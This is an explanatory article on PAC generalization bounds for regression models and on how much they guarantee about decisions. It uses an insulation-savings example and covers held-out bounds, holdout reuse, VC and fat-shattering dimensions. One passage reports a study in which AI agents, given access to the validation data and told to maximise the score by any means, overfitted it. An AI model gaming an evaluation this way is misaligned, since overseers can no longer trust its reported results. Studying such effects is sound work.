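# From test error to decisions: PAC bounds for learned regression models and what they guarantee about choices based on them

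## Training error, test error and the cost of a decision

A regression model is a function that predicts a number for a new case from past cases, such as the price of a flat, the load on a power grid or the right dose of a drug. Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of how accurate such predictions are beyond the data used to build the model. Its typical result is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, an upper limit, holding with high probability, on a model's average error on new cases. People mostly want predictions so they can act on them, but a limit on average error does not by itself limit the loss from a bad decision. Deriving the second limit from the first takes further argument, which fails for some kinds of decision.

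### The insulation example

Suppose a housing agency wants to predict how much energy a house will save after the agency insulates it. It has records of houses it has already insulated. For each house, the *input* x is what the agency knew before the work: floor area, year of construction, wall type, heating system and past energy bills. The *outcome* y is the energy saved per year, scaled so that 0 is no saving and 1 is the largest possible saving. A *model* f turns the input into a prediction f(x), also between 0 and 1. A *loss* measures how wrong a prediction is. Here it is the squared difference (f(x) − y)², so a prediction of 0.5 for a house that saves 0.3 has a loss of 0.04.

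The learning procedure does not consider every conceivable function. It picks from a *hypothesis class* H, which might contain all weighted sums of the inputs, or everything that a neural network of a certain shape can compute as its weights vary. The *training error* of a model is its average loss on the n houses used to fit it. The *test error*, or risk, is its expected loss on a new house:

L̂(f) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²  (training error)

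L(f) = E[(f(x) − y)²]  (test error)

The agency cannot compute L(f) directly, because the expectation is over an unknown distribution, but it can estimate L(f) using 2,000 houses that it did not use to fit the model. The model's mean squared error on these held-out houses is 0.010. The square root of 0.010 is 0.1, so a typical prediction misses by about a tenth of the scale.

All of this assumes that every house, past or future, is an independent draw from the same distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in the theory, and the strength of every result depends on it. Langford's example is a rain forecast learned from past days. Neighbouring days have similar weather, so they are not quite independent, but the assumption is a fair approximation for days that are well apart. The same problem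 arises with houses. Forty identical houses in one terrace, insulated by one contractor before one mild winter, give the agency much less information than forty scattered ones. The assumption of a single distribution can also fail, because owners who applied for insulation may live in draughtier houses than owners who did not. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that more data from the original population does not correct such a shift, which requires new data, recalibration or outside knowledge.

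### Why training error is too low

For a function chosen without looking at the data, training error is an unbiased estimate of test error, because it is an average of n independent losses, each with expectation L(f). By the law of large numbers, it converges to L(f) as n grows. But the agency's procedure chose the model by searching H for a function with small errors on these particular houses, and such a search favours functions whose errors are small there by luck.

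The extreme case is a lookup table that stores the saving of every training house and returns 0 for any other. Its training error is zero (as long as no two houses share an input), and its test error is about that of a model that always predicts 0. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971), the founding paper on this problem, gives an example with the same defect, the class of all open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1. For any sample, one of these sets consists of tiny intervals around exactly the sampled points. This set contains the whole sample, but its total length, and so its probability under a uniform distribution, can be arbitrarily small.

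A less extensive search has a smaller effect. Suppose 100 candidate models all have a test error of exactly 0.010, and their training errors are independent and normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 0.001. The lowest training error will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, or about 0.0075, but the model that achieves it still has a test error of 0.010. In practice the candidates share their data, so their training errors are correlated and the effect per candidate is smaller, but most hypothesis classes contain far more than 100 functions.

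The direction of the bias does not depend on the details. Let f̂ be the function in H with the lowest training error and g the function in H with the lowest test error. Then, on average over samples,

E[L̂(f̂)] ≤ E[L̂(g)] = L(g) ≤ E[L(f̂)].

The left inequality holds because f̂ has the lowest training error in H. The equality holds because g does not depend on the sample. The right inequality holds because no function in H has a lower test error than g. The size of the gap depends on the capacity of H, meaning how many different patterns its functions can fit.

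### What a PAC bound promises

The way out is to ask for a guarantee that covers every function in H at once, so that it covers whichever one the procedure picks. In words: except on a small share of unlucky samples, no function in H has a test error above its training error plus a margin. In symbols, with S for the random sample and ε for the margin,

P_S[ L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + ε(n, δ) for every f in H ] ≥ 1 − δ.

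*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) gives essentially this form for classifiers. The margin shrinks as n grows and widens as δ gets smaller or H gets richer. It does not depend on the distribution, so one can compute it without knowing the distribution.

The subscript S matters because there is always some chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, and δ is the allowance for that. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) separates this chance from the error itself with the example of an urn that holds a very large number of marbles of several types. For ten types, Valiant's formula shows that fewer than 3,000 draws are enough, however common or rare each type is, to have a probability above 99 percent that the types not yet seen make up less than 1 percent of the marbles. The "approximately" in the name refers to this 1 percent of marbles, and the "probably"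 refers to the chance of just under 1 percent that the draws miss more than that. Valiant used a single parameter for both to keep the results short, and remarked that two would be more precise. Later authors use ε for the error and δ for the chance of failure.

So δ = 0.05 means that the method has at most a 5 percent chance of drawing a sample that gives a false bound. It does not mean that the model predicts badly for 5 percent of houses, or that this particular model has a 5 percent chance of violating its bound. Once the agency has its sample, the model is a fixed function with a fixed test error, so the bound is either true or false. If 1,000 agencies each drew their own sample and computed a bound at δ = 0.05, on average at most 50 of them would hold a false one, and those agencies could not tell from their own calculations. Langford classes PAC bounds as confidence intervals because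 all the randomness lies in the draw of the data. Langford also notes that the failure rate can reach the full δ, as it does for the tightest held-out bound on a classifier's error rate once the true error is large enough.

A probability for *this* model's test error, given *these* data, requires Bayesian statistics and therefore a prior distribution over what might be true. Haußmann and colleagues point out more generally that a probabilistic guarantee has no clear meaning until one has said whether the training data, the parameters or the future observations count as random.

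### Where the PAC model came from

Vapnik and Chervonenkis worked in Moscow, where learning machines were a popular research subject in the 1960s. They had drafted their results by July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. Bernoulli's theorem had already shown that the frequency of one event approaches its probability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis added a condition under which the frequencies of a whole class of events approach their probabilities uniformly. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) points to the introduction of their three-page 1968 note, which already describes such a uniform law as "necessary in the construction of learning algorithms".

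Valiant came to the subject from the theory of computation and also required the learner to find its answer in a feasible number of steps, polynomial in the size of the problem. The learner's task was to learn yes-or-no concepts, which Valiant wrote as logical formulas, from examples that could follow any distribution. The name "PAC learning" came later, and Sterkenburg traces it to a 1988 paper by Angluin and Laird. Sterkenburg also notes that modern presentations often drop the requirement of fast computation and keep the statistical part.

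The agency's outcome is a number and its data are noisy, so yes-or-no concepts are too narrow for it. Between 1989 and 1992, theorists extended the PAC model, using statistical decision theory, to cover such cases. In this version, the learner sees an input, chooses an action, and suffers a loss that depends on the action and the outcome. A prediction is one kind of action. The framework also assumes that the action does not affect the outcome, which is harmless for a weather forecast but less so for many other decisions.

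### Noise and excess error

Two houses with identical records can save different amounts, because one family airs the bedrooms all winter and the other does not. No function of x can predict that difference. The best it can do under squared loss is to return the average outcome among houses with input x. This is the *regression function*, f*(x) = E[y | x]. To see how the test error of any other model relates to it, add and subtract f*(x) inside the square:

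(f(x) − y)² = (f(x) − f*(x))² + 2(f(x) − f*(x))(f*(x) − y) + (f*(x) − y)².

Now average over houses. For a given x, the factor f(x) − f*(x) in the middle term is a constant, while f*(x) − y averages to zero by the definition of f*(x). The middle term vanishes, which leaves

L(f) = E[(f(x) − f*(x))²] + E[(f*(x) − y)²].

The term with f is the *excess error*, the average squared distance between the model and the best possible prediction. The other term, the *irreducible noise*, is the same for every model.

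The agency's 0.010 is an estimate of noise plus excess error. If noise accounts for 0.008 of it, the excess error is 0.002 and the model is typically about 0.045 away from f*. But noise could also account for only 0.002, in which case the excess error is 0.008 and the typical distance is about 0.09. Sampling error aside, 0.010 is an upper bound on the excess error, because noise cannot be negative. A tighter bound requires separate knowledge of the noise. Pairs of houses with the same input would provide it, since half the average squared difference between their outcomes estimates the noise, but such pairs are rare when the records are detailed.

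How much of the error is irreducible depends on the inputs. If the agency started to record how many people live in each house and how warm they keep it, part of the old noise would become predictable, and f* would change. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random only in a description that leaves out the microscopic details.

Excess error can have three causes: H may contain nothing close to f*, the sample may be too small to single out the best function in H, or the fitting procedure may stop short of the best fit. According to Bottou, the later work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis separates arguments about learning in the same way, into approximation, estimation and computation. The respective remedies are a richer class, more houses in the sample and a better algorithm, but a richer class tends to require more houses.

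### Decisions and regret

A *decision rule* assigns an action to every input. Suppose insulating a house costs the equivalent of 0.30 on the savings scale, spread over the life of the work. Insulating then gains y − 0.30, and leaving the house alone gains 0. The agency has to decide before it sees y, but the noise averages out, so its expected gain from insulating is f*(x) − 0.30. If it knew f*, it would insulate exactly those houses where f*(x) exceeds 0.30. It has only f, so it insulates where f(x) exceeds 0.30.

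*Regret* is the expected value lost by acting on f instead of f*. Here a house contributes to regret only if f(x) and f*(x) lie on opposite sides of 0.30, and its contribution is the distance from f*(x) to 0.30. If a house has a true average saving of 0.60 and a prediction of 0.45, the prediction is off by 0.15 but causes no regret, because the agency still correctly insulates the house. If the true average is 0.34 and the prediction is 0.27, the prediction is off by only 0.07, but the agency passes the house over and loses 0.04. Regret does not include bad luck. If the agency insulates a house with a true average of 0.40 and the family then saves only 0.20, there is no regret, because the agency would have made the same choice had it known f*.

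Only excess error therefore harms a decision of this type, as long as the payoff depends only on the average outcome. If a household borrows for the work and defaults when the saving falls below 0.10, the spread around the average also matters, and even knowing f* exactly is not enough to make the decision.

There remains the chance δ that the bound itself is false. Let B be the bound on a loss, whether squared error or regret, and M the largest value that the loss can take. On most samples the loss is at most B. On the unlucky ones, which have a total probability of at most δ, it is at most M. Averaged over samples, therefore,

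expected loss ≤ B + δM.

(If B varies with the sample, its average replaces it.) For squared error on the agency's scale, M is 1, so the customary δ = 0.05 adds 0.05, five times the error the agency measured. For regret, the worst case is passing over a house with an average saving of 1, which loses 0.70, so the same δ adds 0.035 per house. In the main theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, the probability of failure falls exponentially with sample size, so the sample needed for a given margin grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 makes that logarithm 2.3 times as large and divides δM by 50. Someone who plans to act on a bound should consider M when choosing δ, and 0.05 will often be too large.

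The agency therefore has to find out how large the model's error is on new houses and how much that error costs the person who acts on the prediction.

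## Bounding the error of a finished model with held-out data

The simplest way to bound a model's test error is to try the model on cases that weren't used to build it. The agency picks 2,000 houses at random from its records and sets them aside before fitting any model. It uses the other houses for every choice that shapes the model, such as which inputs to include, what kind of model to fit and when to stop training. Then it fixes the model, computes the average squared error on the 2,000 houses and adds a margin for sampling error.

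If the model is fixed before the held-out houses are used, its losses on them are independent draws from one distribution, whose mean is the test error. Schmidt (2025) warns in *Testing for Overfitting* that the losses no longer have this property if someone adjusts the model's settings to lower its held-out error, which then becomes as unreliable as training error.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far the average of n independent losses between 0 and 1 is likely to fall below its expectation. The probability that it falls short by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin. Write L̂ₕ(f) for the held-out error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

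L(f) ≤ L̂ₕ(f) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For the agency, n is 2,000 and δ is 0.05, so the square-root term is √(ln(20)/4,000), or about 0.027. Adding the held-out error of 0.010 gives a bound of 0.037.

The margin is nearly three times the error, and halving it would take four times as many houses. Roth's draft textbook, *Uncertain*, states the inequality for losses with any known range. If losses lie between 0 and b, the margin is b times as wide as it is for losses between 0 and 1.

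### The empirical Bernstein bound

Hoeffding's margin is wide because it has to hold for every distribution on the scale from 0 to 1. One of these gives each house a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, which produces a variance of 1/4, the largest possible. The agency's losses are nothing like that. Suppose the squared errors on its 2,000 houses have a variance of 0.0004, or a standard deviation of 0.02. (Normally distributed prediction errors of the same average size would give 0.0002, so this allows for some unusually large misses.)

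An older result, Bennett's inequality, gives a narrower margin when the variance is small, but it requires the true variance, which nobody knows. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a version that uses the sample variance V instead. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(f) ≤ L̂ₕ(f) + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The logarithm of 40 is about 3.69, so the term with V is 0.0012 and the remaining term is 0.0043. The margin is therefore 0.0055 and the bound is 0.0155. The agency would need about 49,000 held-out houses to get an equally narrow margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

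Low variance helps so much because the average of n losses has a standard deviation of √(V/n). For the agency this is 0.00045. With a variance of 1/4 it would be 0.011, 25 times as large, and Hoeffding's margin must allow for that case. An accurate model must also have low variance in its losses, because a loss between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so the variance cannot exceed the mean. With a mean of 0.010, the variance is largest when the model is exactly right for 99 percent of houses and wrong by the whole scale for 1 percent. Even then the variance is only 0.0099, and the bound would be about 0.020.

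The term without V allows for large losses that may be too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose 0.15 percent of all houses have a loss of 1. A sample of 2,000 has a 5 percent chance of containing none of them, and it would then look just like the agency's, even though these houses add 0.0015 to the test error. Without further assumptions, no method can therefore give a bound much below 0.0115 at δ = 0.05. Most of the gap between 0.0115 and 0.0155 comes from not knowing the variance, because Bennett's inequality with a known variance of 0.0004 gives 0.0116. This increase makes up about 0.004 of the 0.0055 margin. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls the increase relatively small, which is true when the term with V dominates, but not here.

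The bound of 0.0155 also applies to the excess error, so the typical distance between the model and f* is at most about 0.12. Lowering δ to 0.001 raises the bound to 0.0206 but reduces the limit on the expected squared error, B + δM, from about 0.066 to about 0.022.

### Losses without an upper limit

Both inequalities need a known maximum loss. The agency has one because its scale ends at 1. If it measured savings in kilowatt-hours, one house with a heated swimming pool could produce a larger error than a thousand ordinary houses combined. Losses are *heavy-tailed* when rare, very large values contribute much of the average. A sample can easily miss these values, and then the held-out error is far too low.

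One remedy is clipping, which counts every loss above some limit c as exactly c. The clipped losses have a known range, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with a margin c times as wide. This bounds only the average clipped loss. Bounding the part cut off, which is the average amount by which losses exceed c, requires an assumption about the tail. If the average squared loss is at most m, the part cut off is at most m/(4c). On the agency's scale, m = 0.0005 would match the sample, and c = 0.25 would then give a margin of 0.0068 plus 0.0005 for the part cut off. Adding these to the average clipped test loss gives a bound of 0.0173, much better than the 0.037 obtained without clipping, but it depends on the agency's assumed value of m. No assumption about the tail is necessary if missing by more than half the scale does no more harm than missing by half.

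The other common remedy is the *median of means*, which splits the held-out cases into groups, averages the losses within each group, and takes the median of these averages. An extreme loss distorts only its own group's average, and the median stays close to the true mean as long as more than half of the averages do. Let σ be the standard deviation of the loss. With k groups of n/k cases, Chebyshev's inequality implies that each group's average differs from the true mean by more than 2σ√(k/n) with probability at most 1/4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that at least half of the averages are this far off is at most exp(−k/8). Taking k = 8 ln(1/δ) groups reduces this bound to δ and gives a margin of σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n).

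This estimator gives a smaller margin than the plain average only when δ is small. At δ = 0.001 and σ = 0.02, the agency would form 56 groups and get a margin of about 0.007, compared with 0.014 from applying Chebyshev's inequality to the plain average. At δ = 0.05, the plain average gives the smaller margin. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys this estimator and alternatives such as the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging.

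According to *ℓ₁-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2018), the median of means, unlike truncation, requires no prior knowledge of the distribution. That is true of computing the estimate, but the margin still contains σ, so a numerical guarantee requires an upper bound on σ. For squared error, such a bound is a strong assumption, because the variance of a squared error depends on the fourth power of the error and can be infinite even when the average squared error is finite.

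### Testing several models on the same houses

If the agency settles on k finished models before looking at the 2,000 houses, it can test them all on those houses and keep the best, allowing each model's bound a failure probability of δ/k. The chance that any of the k bounds fails is then at most δ, so the guarantee covers whichever model the agency picks. This adds ln k to the logarithm in each formula, ln(1/δ) or ln(2/δ). With 100 models, an error of 0.010 for the chosen one and the same variance as before, the Hoeffding bound rises from 0.037 to 0.054 and the empirical Bernstein bound from 0.0155 to 0.0215. With 10,000 models, they are 0.065 and 0.027.

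This calculation fails if the agency looks at one model's score before designing the next. The list must then include every model that some sequence of scores could have led to. Even if the modellers hear only "better" or "not better" after each attempt, 100 attempts can lead to almost 2¹⁰⁰ possible models. The natural logarithm of that number is 69, so the Hoeffding margin is 0.134, compared with 0.044 for 100 models fixed in advance. For k attempts, the margin grows with √k instead of √(ln k).

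Growth at this rate can occur in practice. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) showed that the error of an ordinary machine learning competition leaderboard, where entrants see a score after each submission, can grow as √k. They also demonstrated a practical attack, in which an attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score well, and combines them by majority vote. The combination scores well on the test set but no better than chance on new data. A modeller who tries many small changes and keeps each one that lowers the held-out error is doing something similar without meaning to.

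In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) measured the effect on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then built a classifier in which the 500 most strongly correlated attributes voted on the label. It was right on over 63 percent of the held-out cases.

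Their remedy is a *reusable holdout*, a program called Thresholdout that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. For each model, it compares the average loss on the training data and the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the analyst gets only the training figure. Otherwise the analyst gets the held-out figure with noise added, and the program deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about the held-out cases except when a model has overfitted. In the noise experiment, this prevented the false 63 percent.

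The theorem behind Thresholdout allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with n, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. But its constants are so large that, for 100 questions answered to within 0.01, with an overfitting budget of one and a 5 percent chance of failure, the theorem requires about 140 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment than the proof requires. An organisation like the agency will usually do better to keep a second held-out set that nobody opens until the model is final.

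### How much harm reuse has done in practice

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years, so we can see what reuse does when nobody is trying to cheat. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs and a standard benchmark for almost a decade. They took candidate images from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed the right object, as the makers of ImageNet had done. They then sampled 10,000 images to match the original set in how often workers selected them.

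Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, and the best model dropped from 83 to 72 percent. Sampling error could explain only about one point. Recht and colleagues found that each point of improvement on the old images came with 1.1 points on the new ones, so later models lost less than earlier ones. If reuse had caused the rest of the drop, later models should have lost more, because their designers had had more time to adapt to the old test set. When Recht and colleagues instead chose the images that workers had selected most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, though they could not exclude a loss from reuse that was the same for every model.

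There is little room for such a loss. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, pointed out that Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's selection rate from only about ten workers. The candidate images were worse on average than ImageNet's, so a candidate with a high measured rate was often a poorer image that had scored well by chance, just as the model with the lowest training error often owes its rank to chance. When Engstrom and colleagues measured the rates again with 40 workers per image and corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points of average loss remained unexplained.

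More recent experiments also find that ordinary reuse does little damage. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and text classifiers and compared choosing settings on a separate validation set with choosing them directly on the test set. With 30 random settings to choose from, using the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a large image benchmark and by up to 2.8 points on a small language benchmark. The ranking of the models hardly changed. That is enough for a leaderboard, but the agency needs the error itself, and inflated accuracy makes the error look smaller than it is. Fregonara and colleagues did not test regression, and they cite earlier work suggesting that the effect may be larger there.

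AI agents can now try hundreds of models without a person choosing any of them. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let agents based on Anthropic's Claude search for better models on eight tasks, with a validation score after each attempt. Performance on data the agents never saw stayed close to the validation score. The paper's explanation is that good strategies can be described briefly. A fresh agent that received only a 32-token description and the training data matched the original to within 5 percent at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Few short descriptions exist, so few models could have resulted, and the bound's penalty for the search depends on the logarithm of that number. When the agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score by any means, they overfitted, and the short descriptions no longer reproduced their results.

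Bertran and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents learned only whether an attempt had beaten the best so far. The agents did just as well, and with feedback restricted this way, the possible histories can be counted. With at most 50 attempts and 7 improvements, there are about 14 million ways to reach the last improvement, which gives a margin of 4.7 percentage points on 5,000 validation cases, compared with 2.4 for the first model. An organisation that expects to reuse its held-out data can restrict feedback in this way from the start and keep a valid bound.

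The protection weakens when a test reports many scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that when users may weight several criteria as they like, the test set size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. For a fixed number of criteria it grows as ln k, but once the number of criteria is of order ln k, it grows as √k. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of existing models. When the attacker received feedback on separate tasks, its final entry ranked first on the reused test set but not on fresh data in 95 percent of trials on average. With feedback on the overall score alone, this happened in 49 percent. These attacks were deliberate, and it is unknown how often the problem arises in normal development. Still, an agency that publishes held-out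 errors by region, wall type and decade of construction gives its modellers more to overfit to than one that publishes a single number.

### When to hold data out

The held-out margin depends on the number of houses, on δ and, in the empirical Bernstein bound, on the spread of the losses, but not on the hypothesis class. A weighted sum of five inputs and a neural network with a billion weights have the same margin if their held-out losses are the same. The agency could test a model bought from a company that keeps its methods secret, as long as the company has never seen the 2,000 houses.

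A capacity-based bound has to hold for every function in the class at once, and only the use of more data can offset this. Suppose the agency has 10,000 records. If it holds out 2,000, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.027. If it fits the model to all 10,000, the bound for a class of k functions includes an added ln k term, and the margin is that small only when k is at most 160,000. A model with three weights that can each take 55 values already exceeds that limit. For a finished model and an untouched test set of a few thousand cases, holding data out therefore gives a tighter bound than capacity does for all but very small classes.

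Holding out data leaves the model 8,000 houses to learn from instead of 10,000. In many simple models, the part of the error due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so training on fewer houses raises it by a quarter. An increase from 0.001 to 0.00125, for example, is far smaller than the margin. If the agency later refits the model on all 10,000 houses, the new model will probably be better, but the bound applies only to the old one.

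Holding out data is a much worse trade when records are few. An agency with 200 houses that holds out 100 gives up half its training data, and the term without V in the empirical Bernstein bound is alone 0.087, almost nine times the error the agency is trying to certify. The agency would have to get its guarantee from the same houses it uses to fit the model.

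## Bounding the error of a model chosen from a class

An agency with too few houses to set any aside for testing needs a margin between training and test error that holds for every function in the hypothesis class at once. The required margin depends on the class and is easiest to calculate when the class is finite.

### Finite classes

Suppose H contains k functions, and the agency settled on H before looking at its data. For one function, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most exp(−2nt²) that training error falls short of test error by t or more. The probability that this happens to at least one of the k functions is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, k·exp(−2nt²). This step is known as the *union bound*. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin: with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H satisfies

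L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + √( (ln k + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

In effect, the agency tests k finished models on the same houses and keeps the best, so the formula is the same as for testing several models on one held-out set.

Suppose the agency predicts savings from four inputs and allows each weight 32 possible values. Each weight then takes five bits and the model takes 20, so the class contains k = 2²⁰ functions, or about a million. With 2,000 houses, all used for fitting, and δ = 0.05, the margin is √((13.9 + 3.0)/4,000), or about 0.065. A training error of 0.010 then guarantees a test error of at most 0.075. The margin was 0.027 for a single function fixed in advance, so searching through a million functions makes it only 2.4 times as wide. Each further bit adds 0.69 to the numerator, so the number of houses needed for a given margin grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits. If the losses have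 a variance of 0.0004, as before, the empirical Bernstein bound reduces the margin to 0.023.

An agency with only 200 houses gets a weaker guarantee by fitting on all of them than by holding out half. If it fits on all 200, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.205 for the 20-bit class, and the empirical Bernstein bound is no better. Holding out half gives a margin of 0.092. Fitting on all 200 would match that only if the class had no more than about 40 functions.

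The bound also limits how much worse the chosen model can be than the best one in the class. Let f̂ have the lowest training error in H and g the lowest test error. With probability at least 0.95, L(f̂) is at most L̂(f̂) + 0.065, which is at most L̂(g) + 0.065. Because g does not depend on the sample, L̂(g) is at most L(g) + 0.027, also with probability at least 0.95. Both bounds therefore hold with probability at least 0.90, and when they do, the test error of f̂ is within about 0.09 of the lowest in the class. A class is *learnable* if, for any distribution, some procedure can bring this difference below any desired value given enough data, and the same procedure works for every distribution.

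The union bound is loose because it adds the failure probabilities as if every function failed on different samples, but nearly identical functions fail on nearly the same samples. It also gives no bound when the weights can be any real numbers, because k is then infinite.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem for yes-or-no predictions by counting the patterns of answers that the functions produce on the sample, instead of counting the functions. For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "insulate if the floor area is below a", but on m houses with different floor areas they produce only m + 1 patterns. The *growth function* τ(m) is the largest number of patterns that a class can produce on any m inputs.

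A class *shatters* a set of m inputs if it can produce all 2ᵐ patterns of acceptance and rejection on them. Its *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set it shatters. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) work out several cases in *Understanding Machine Learning*. The floor-area rules have VC dimension 1. They shatter one house but never two, since no rule of this form rejects the smaller house and accepts the larger. Rules that accept an interval of floor areas have VC dimension 2, because they cannot accept the smallest and largest of three houses while rejecting the middle one. Rules that accept a rectangle, such as a range of floor areas combined with a range of construction years, have VC dimension 4. The VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters in these examples, but rules based on the sign of a sine wave with one adjustable frequency have infinite VC dimension.

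The growth function τ(m) equals 2ᵐ when m is at most the VC dimension d. For larger m, Sauer's lemma limits τ(m) to the number of subsets of m inputs with at most d members, which grows only as the d-th power of m. For rectangles and 2,000 houses, that limit is about 670 billion patterns, out of roughly 10⁶⁰² conceivable ones. This is a little over 2³⁹, so the infinite class of rectangles produces at most about as many patterns on the agency's houses as there are functions in a class with 39-bit descriptions.

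The union bound does not apply to these patterns directly, because the sample determines which patterns exist. The proof gets around this with an imaginary second sample of n houses. If some function has a training error far below its test error, its error on the second sample will probably be much higher too. Both samples come from the same distribution, so one can toss a coin for each i and, on heads, swap the i-th house of one sample with the i-th house of the other without changing any probability. Once the 2n houses are given, at most τ(2n) patterns matter, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the coin tosses can separate the two errors for each pattern. From this, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive a bound on the expected value of the largest gap between training and test error in the class:

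(4 + √(ln τ(2n))) / √(2n).

For rectangles and 2,000 houses, the bound is 0.15. That is a weak guarantee for an error rate, but it holds for every distribution and for infinitely many rules.

For yes-or-no predictions, a finite VC dimension d is sufficient and necessary for learning. To get within ε of the best error rate in the class with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples. If some function in the class makes no errors, on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples is enough. If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough for all distributions, because for every m the class shatters some set of 2m inputs. Whatever the answers on m of those inputs, some function in the class fits them along with any answers on the other m, so m examples may provide no information about the rest.

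### Why real-valued predictions need a scale

The agency's model predicts a number, so even a single house allows infinitely many predictions. Counting only the patterns of predictions above and below a threshold exaggerates the capacity of some classes. For example, the class of all functions with values between 0.499 and 0.501 can produce every pattern above and below 0.5 on any set of houses, so its capacity by this count is infinite. But any two of these functions differ by at most 0.002 on every house, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters.

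The *fat-shattering dimension* therefore counts only variation of at least a given size γ. It is the largest d for which we can choose inputs x₁, …, x_d and thresholds r₁, …, r_d so that, however we label the inputs "high" or "low", some function in the class is at least rᵢ + γ/2 at every high input xᵢ and at most rᵢ − γ/2 at every low one. The class of all functions with values between 0.499 and 0.501 has infinite dimension at γ = 0.002 and dimension zero at any larger γ.

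A more typical example is a model that predicts savings from the age of the house alone. Age is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and H contains every function of age whose values lie between 0 and 1 and whose slope is never steeper than 1. If two ages have the same threshold, a function that is high at one and low at the other must change by at least γ between them. If the thresholds differ, one of the two high-low patterns requires a larger change. Because the slope is at most 1, the ages must be at least γ apart, and a spacing of exactly γ is enough when every threshold is 0.5. The dimension is therefore the number of points that fit into the interval at spacing γ, which is 11 for γ = 0.1 and 101 for γ = 0.01. It is finite for every positive γ but grows without limit as γ shrinks.

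Theorists knew by the late 1990s that a finite fat-shattering dimension makes a class learnable, but their proofs lost something in the scale. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, removed the loss. For any class of bounded functions and any γ > 0, they proved that three conditions are equivalent:

- The fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale above γ.
- With enough data, the sample average of every function in the class is within γ of its expectation, plus an arbitrarily small ε (*uniform convergence* at scale γ).
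- With enough data, some learner's expected absolute error is within γ/2 of the lowest in the class, again plus ε (*learnability* at scale γ/2).

The class of functions with values between 0.499 and 0.501 shows why one scale is half the other. It contains functions that equal 0.501 on the sampled houses and 0.499 on all others, so a sample average can be off by the full 0.002. But a learner that always predicts 0.5 is within 0.001 of every function in the class.

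The number of examples needed is of order d/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension at a scale slightly above γ. The best earlier bound for learning at the γ/2 scale, proved by Long in 2001, was of order d/ε³. At ε = 0.01, the newer bound is a hundred times smaller, ignoring logarithms.

The proof uses a *cover*, a finite set of functions such that every function in H is close to one of them on the sampled inputs. The finite-class argument then applies to the cover. Aiyer and colleagues build the cover directly, by dividing the class into boxes and repeatedly refining them. Earlier proofs first bounded how many functions could lie far from one another, which doubled the scale.

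A theorem that holds for every class gives loose bounds for any particular one. Suppose the agency wants to be sure that no slope-limited function of age has an average absolute error on the sample more than 0.2 below its true value. With the constants in the proof by Aiyer and colleagues, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this requires a sample of a billion houses or more. With a cover made for this class, 2,000 are enough. Dividing both age and savings into steps of 0.05 gives a cover of about 70 billion step functions, and every function in the class is within 0.05 of one of them. For 2,000 houses, the finite-class margin is 0.084. Replacing a function by its nearest step function adds at most 0.05 on the sample and 0.05 on new houses, for a total of 0.184. The general theorem establishes which classes are learnable, but a bound for the class actually in use is more suitable for certifying a model.

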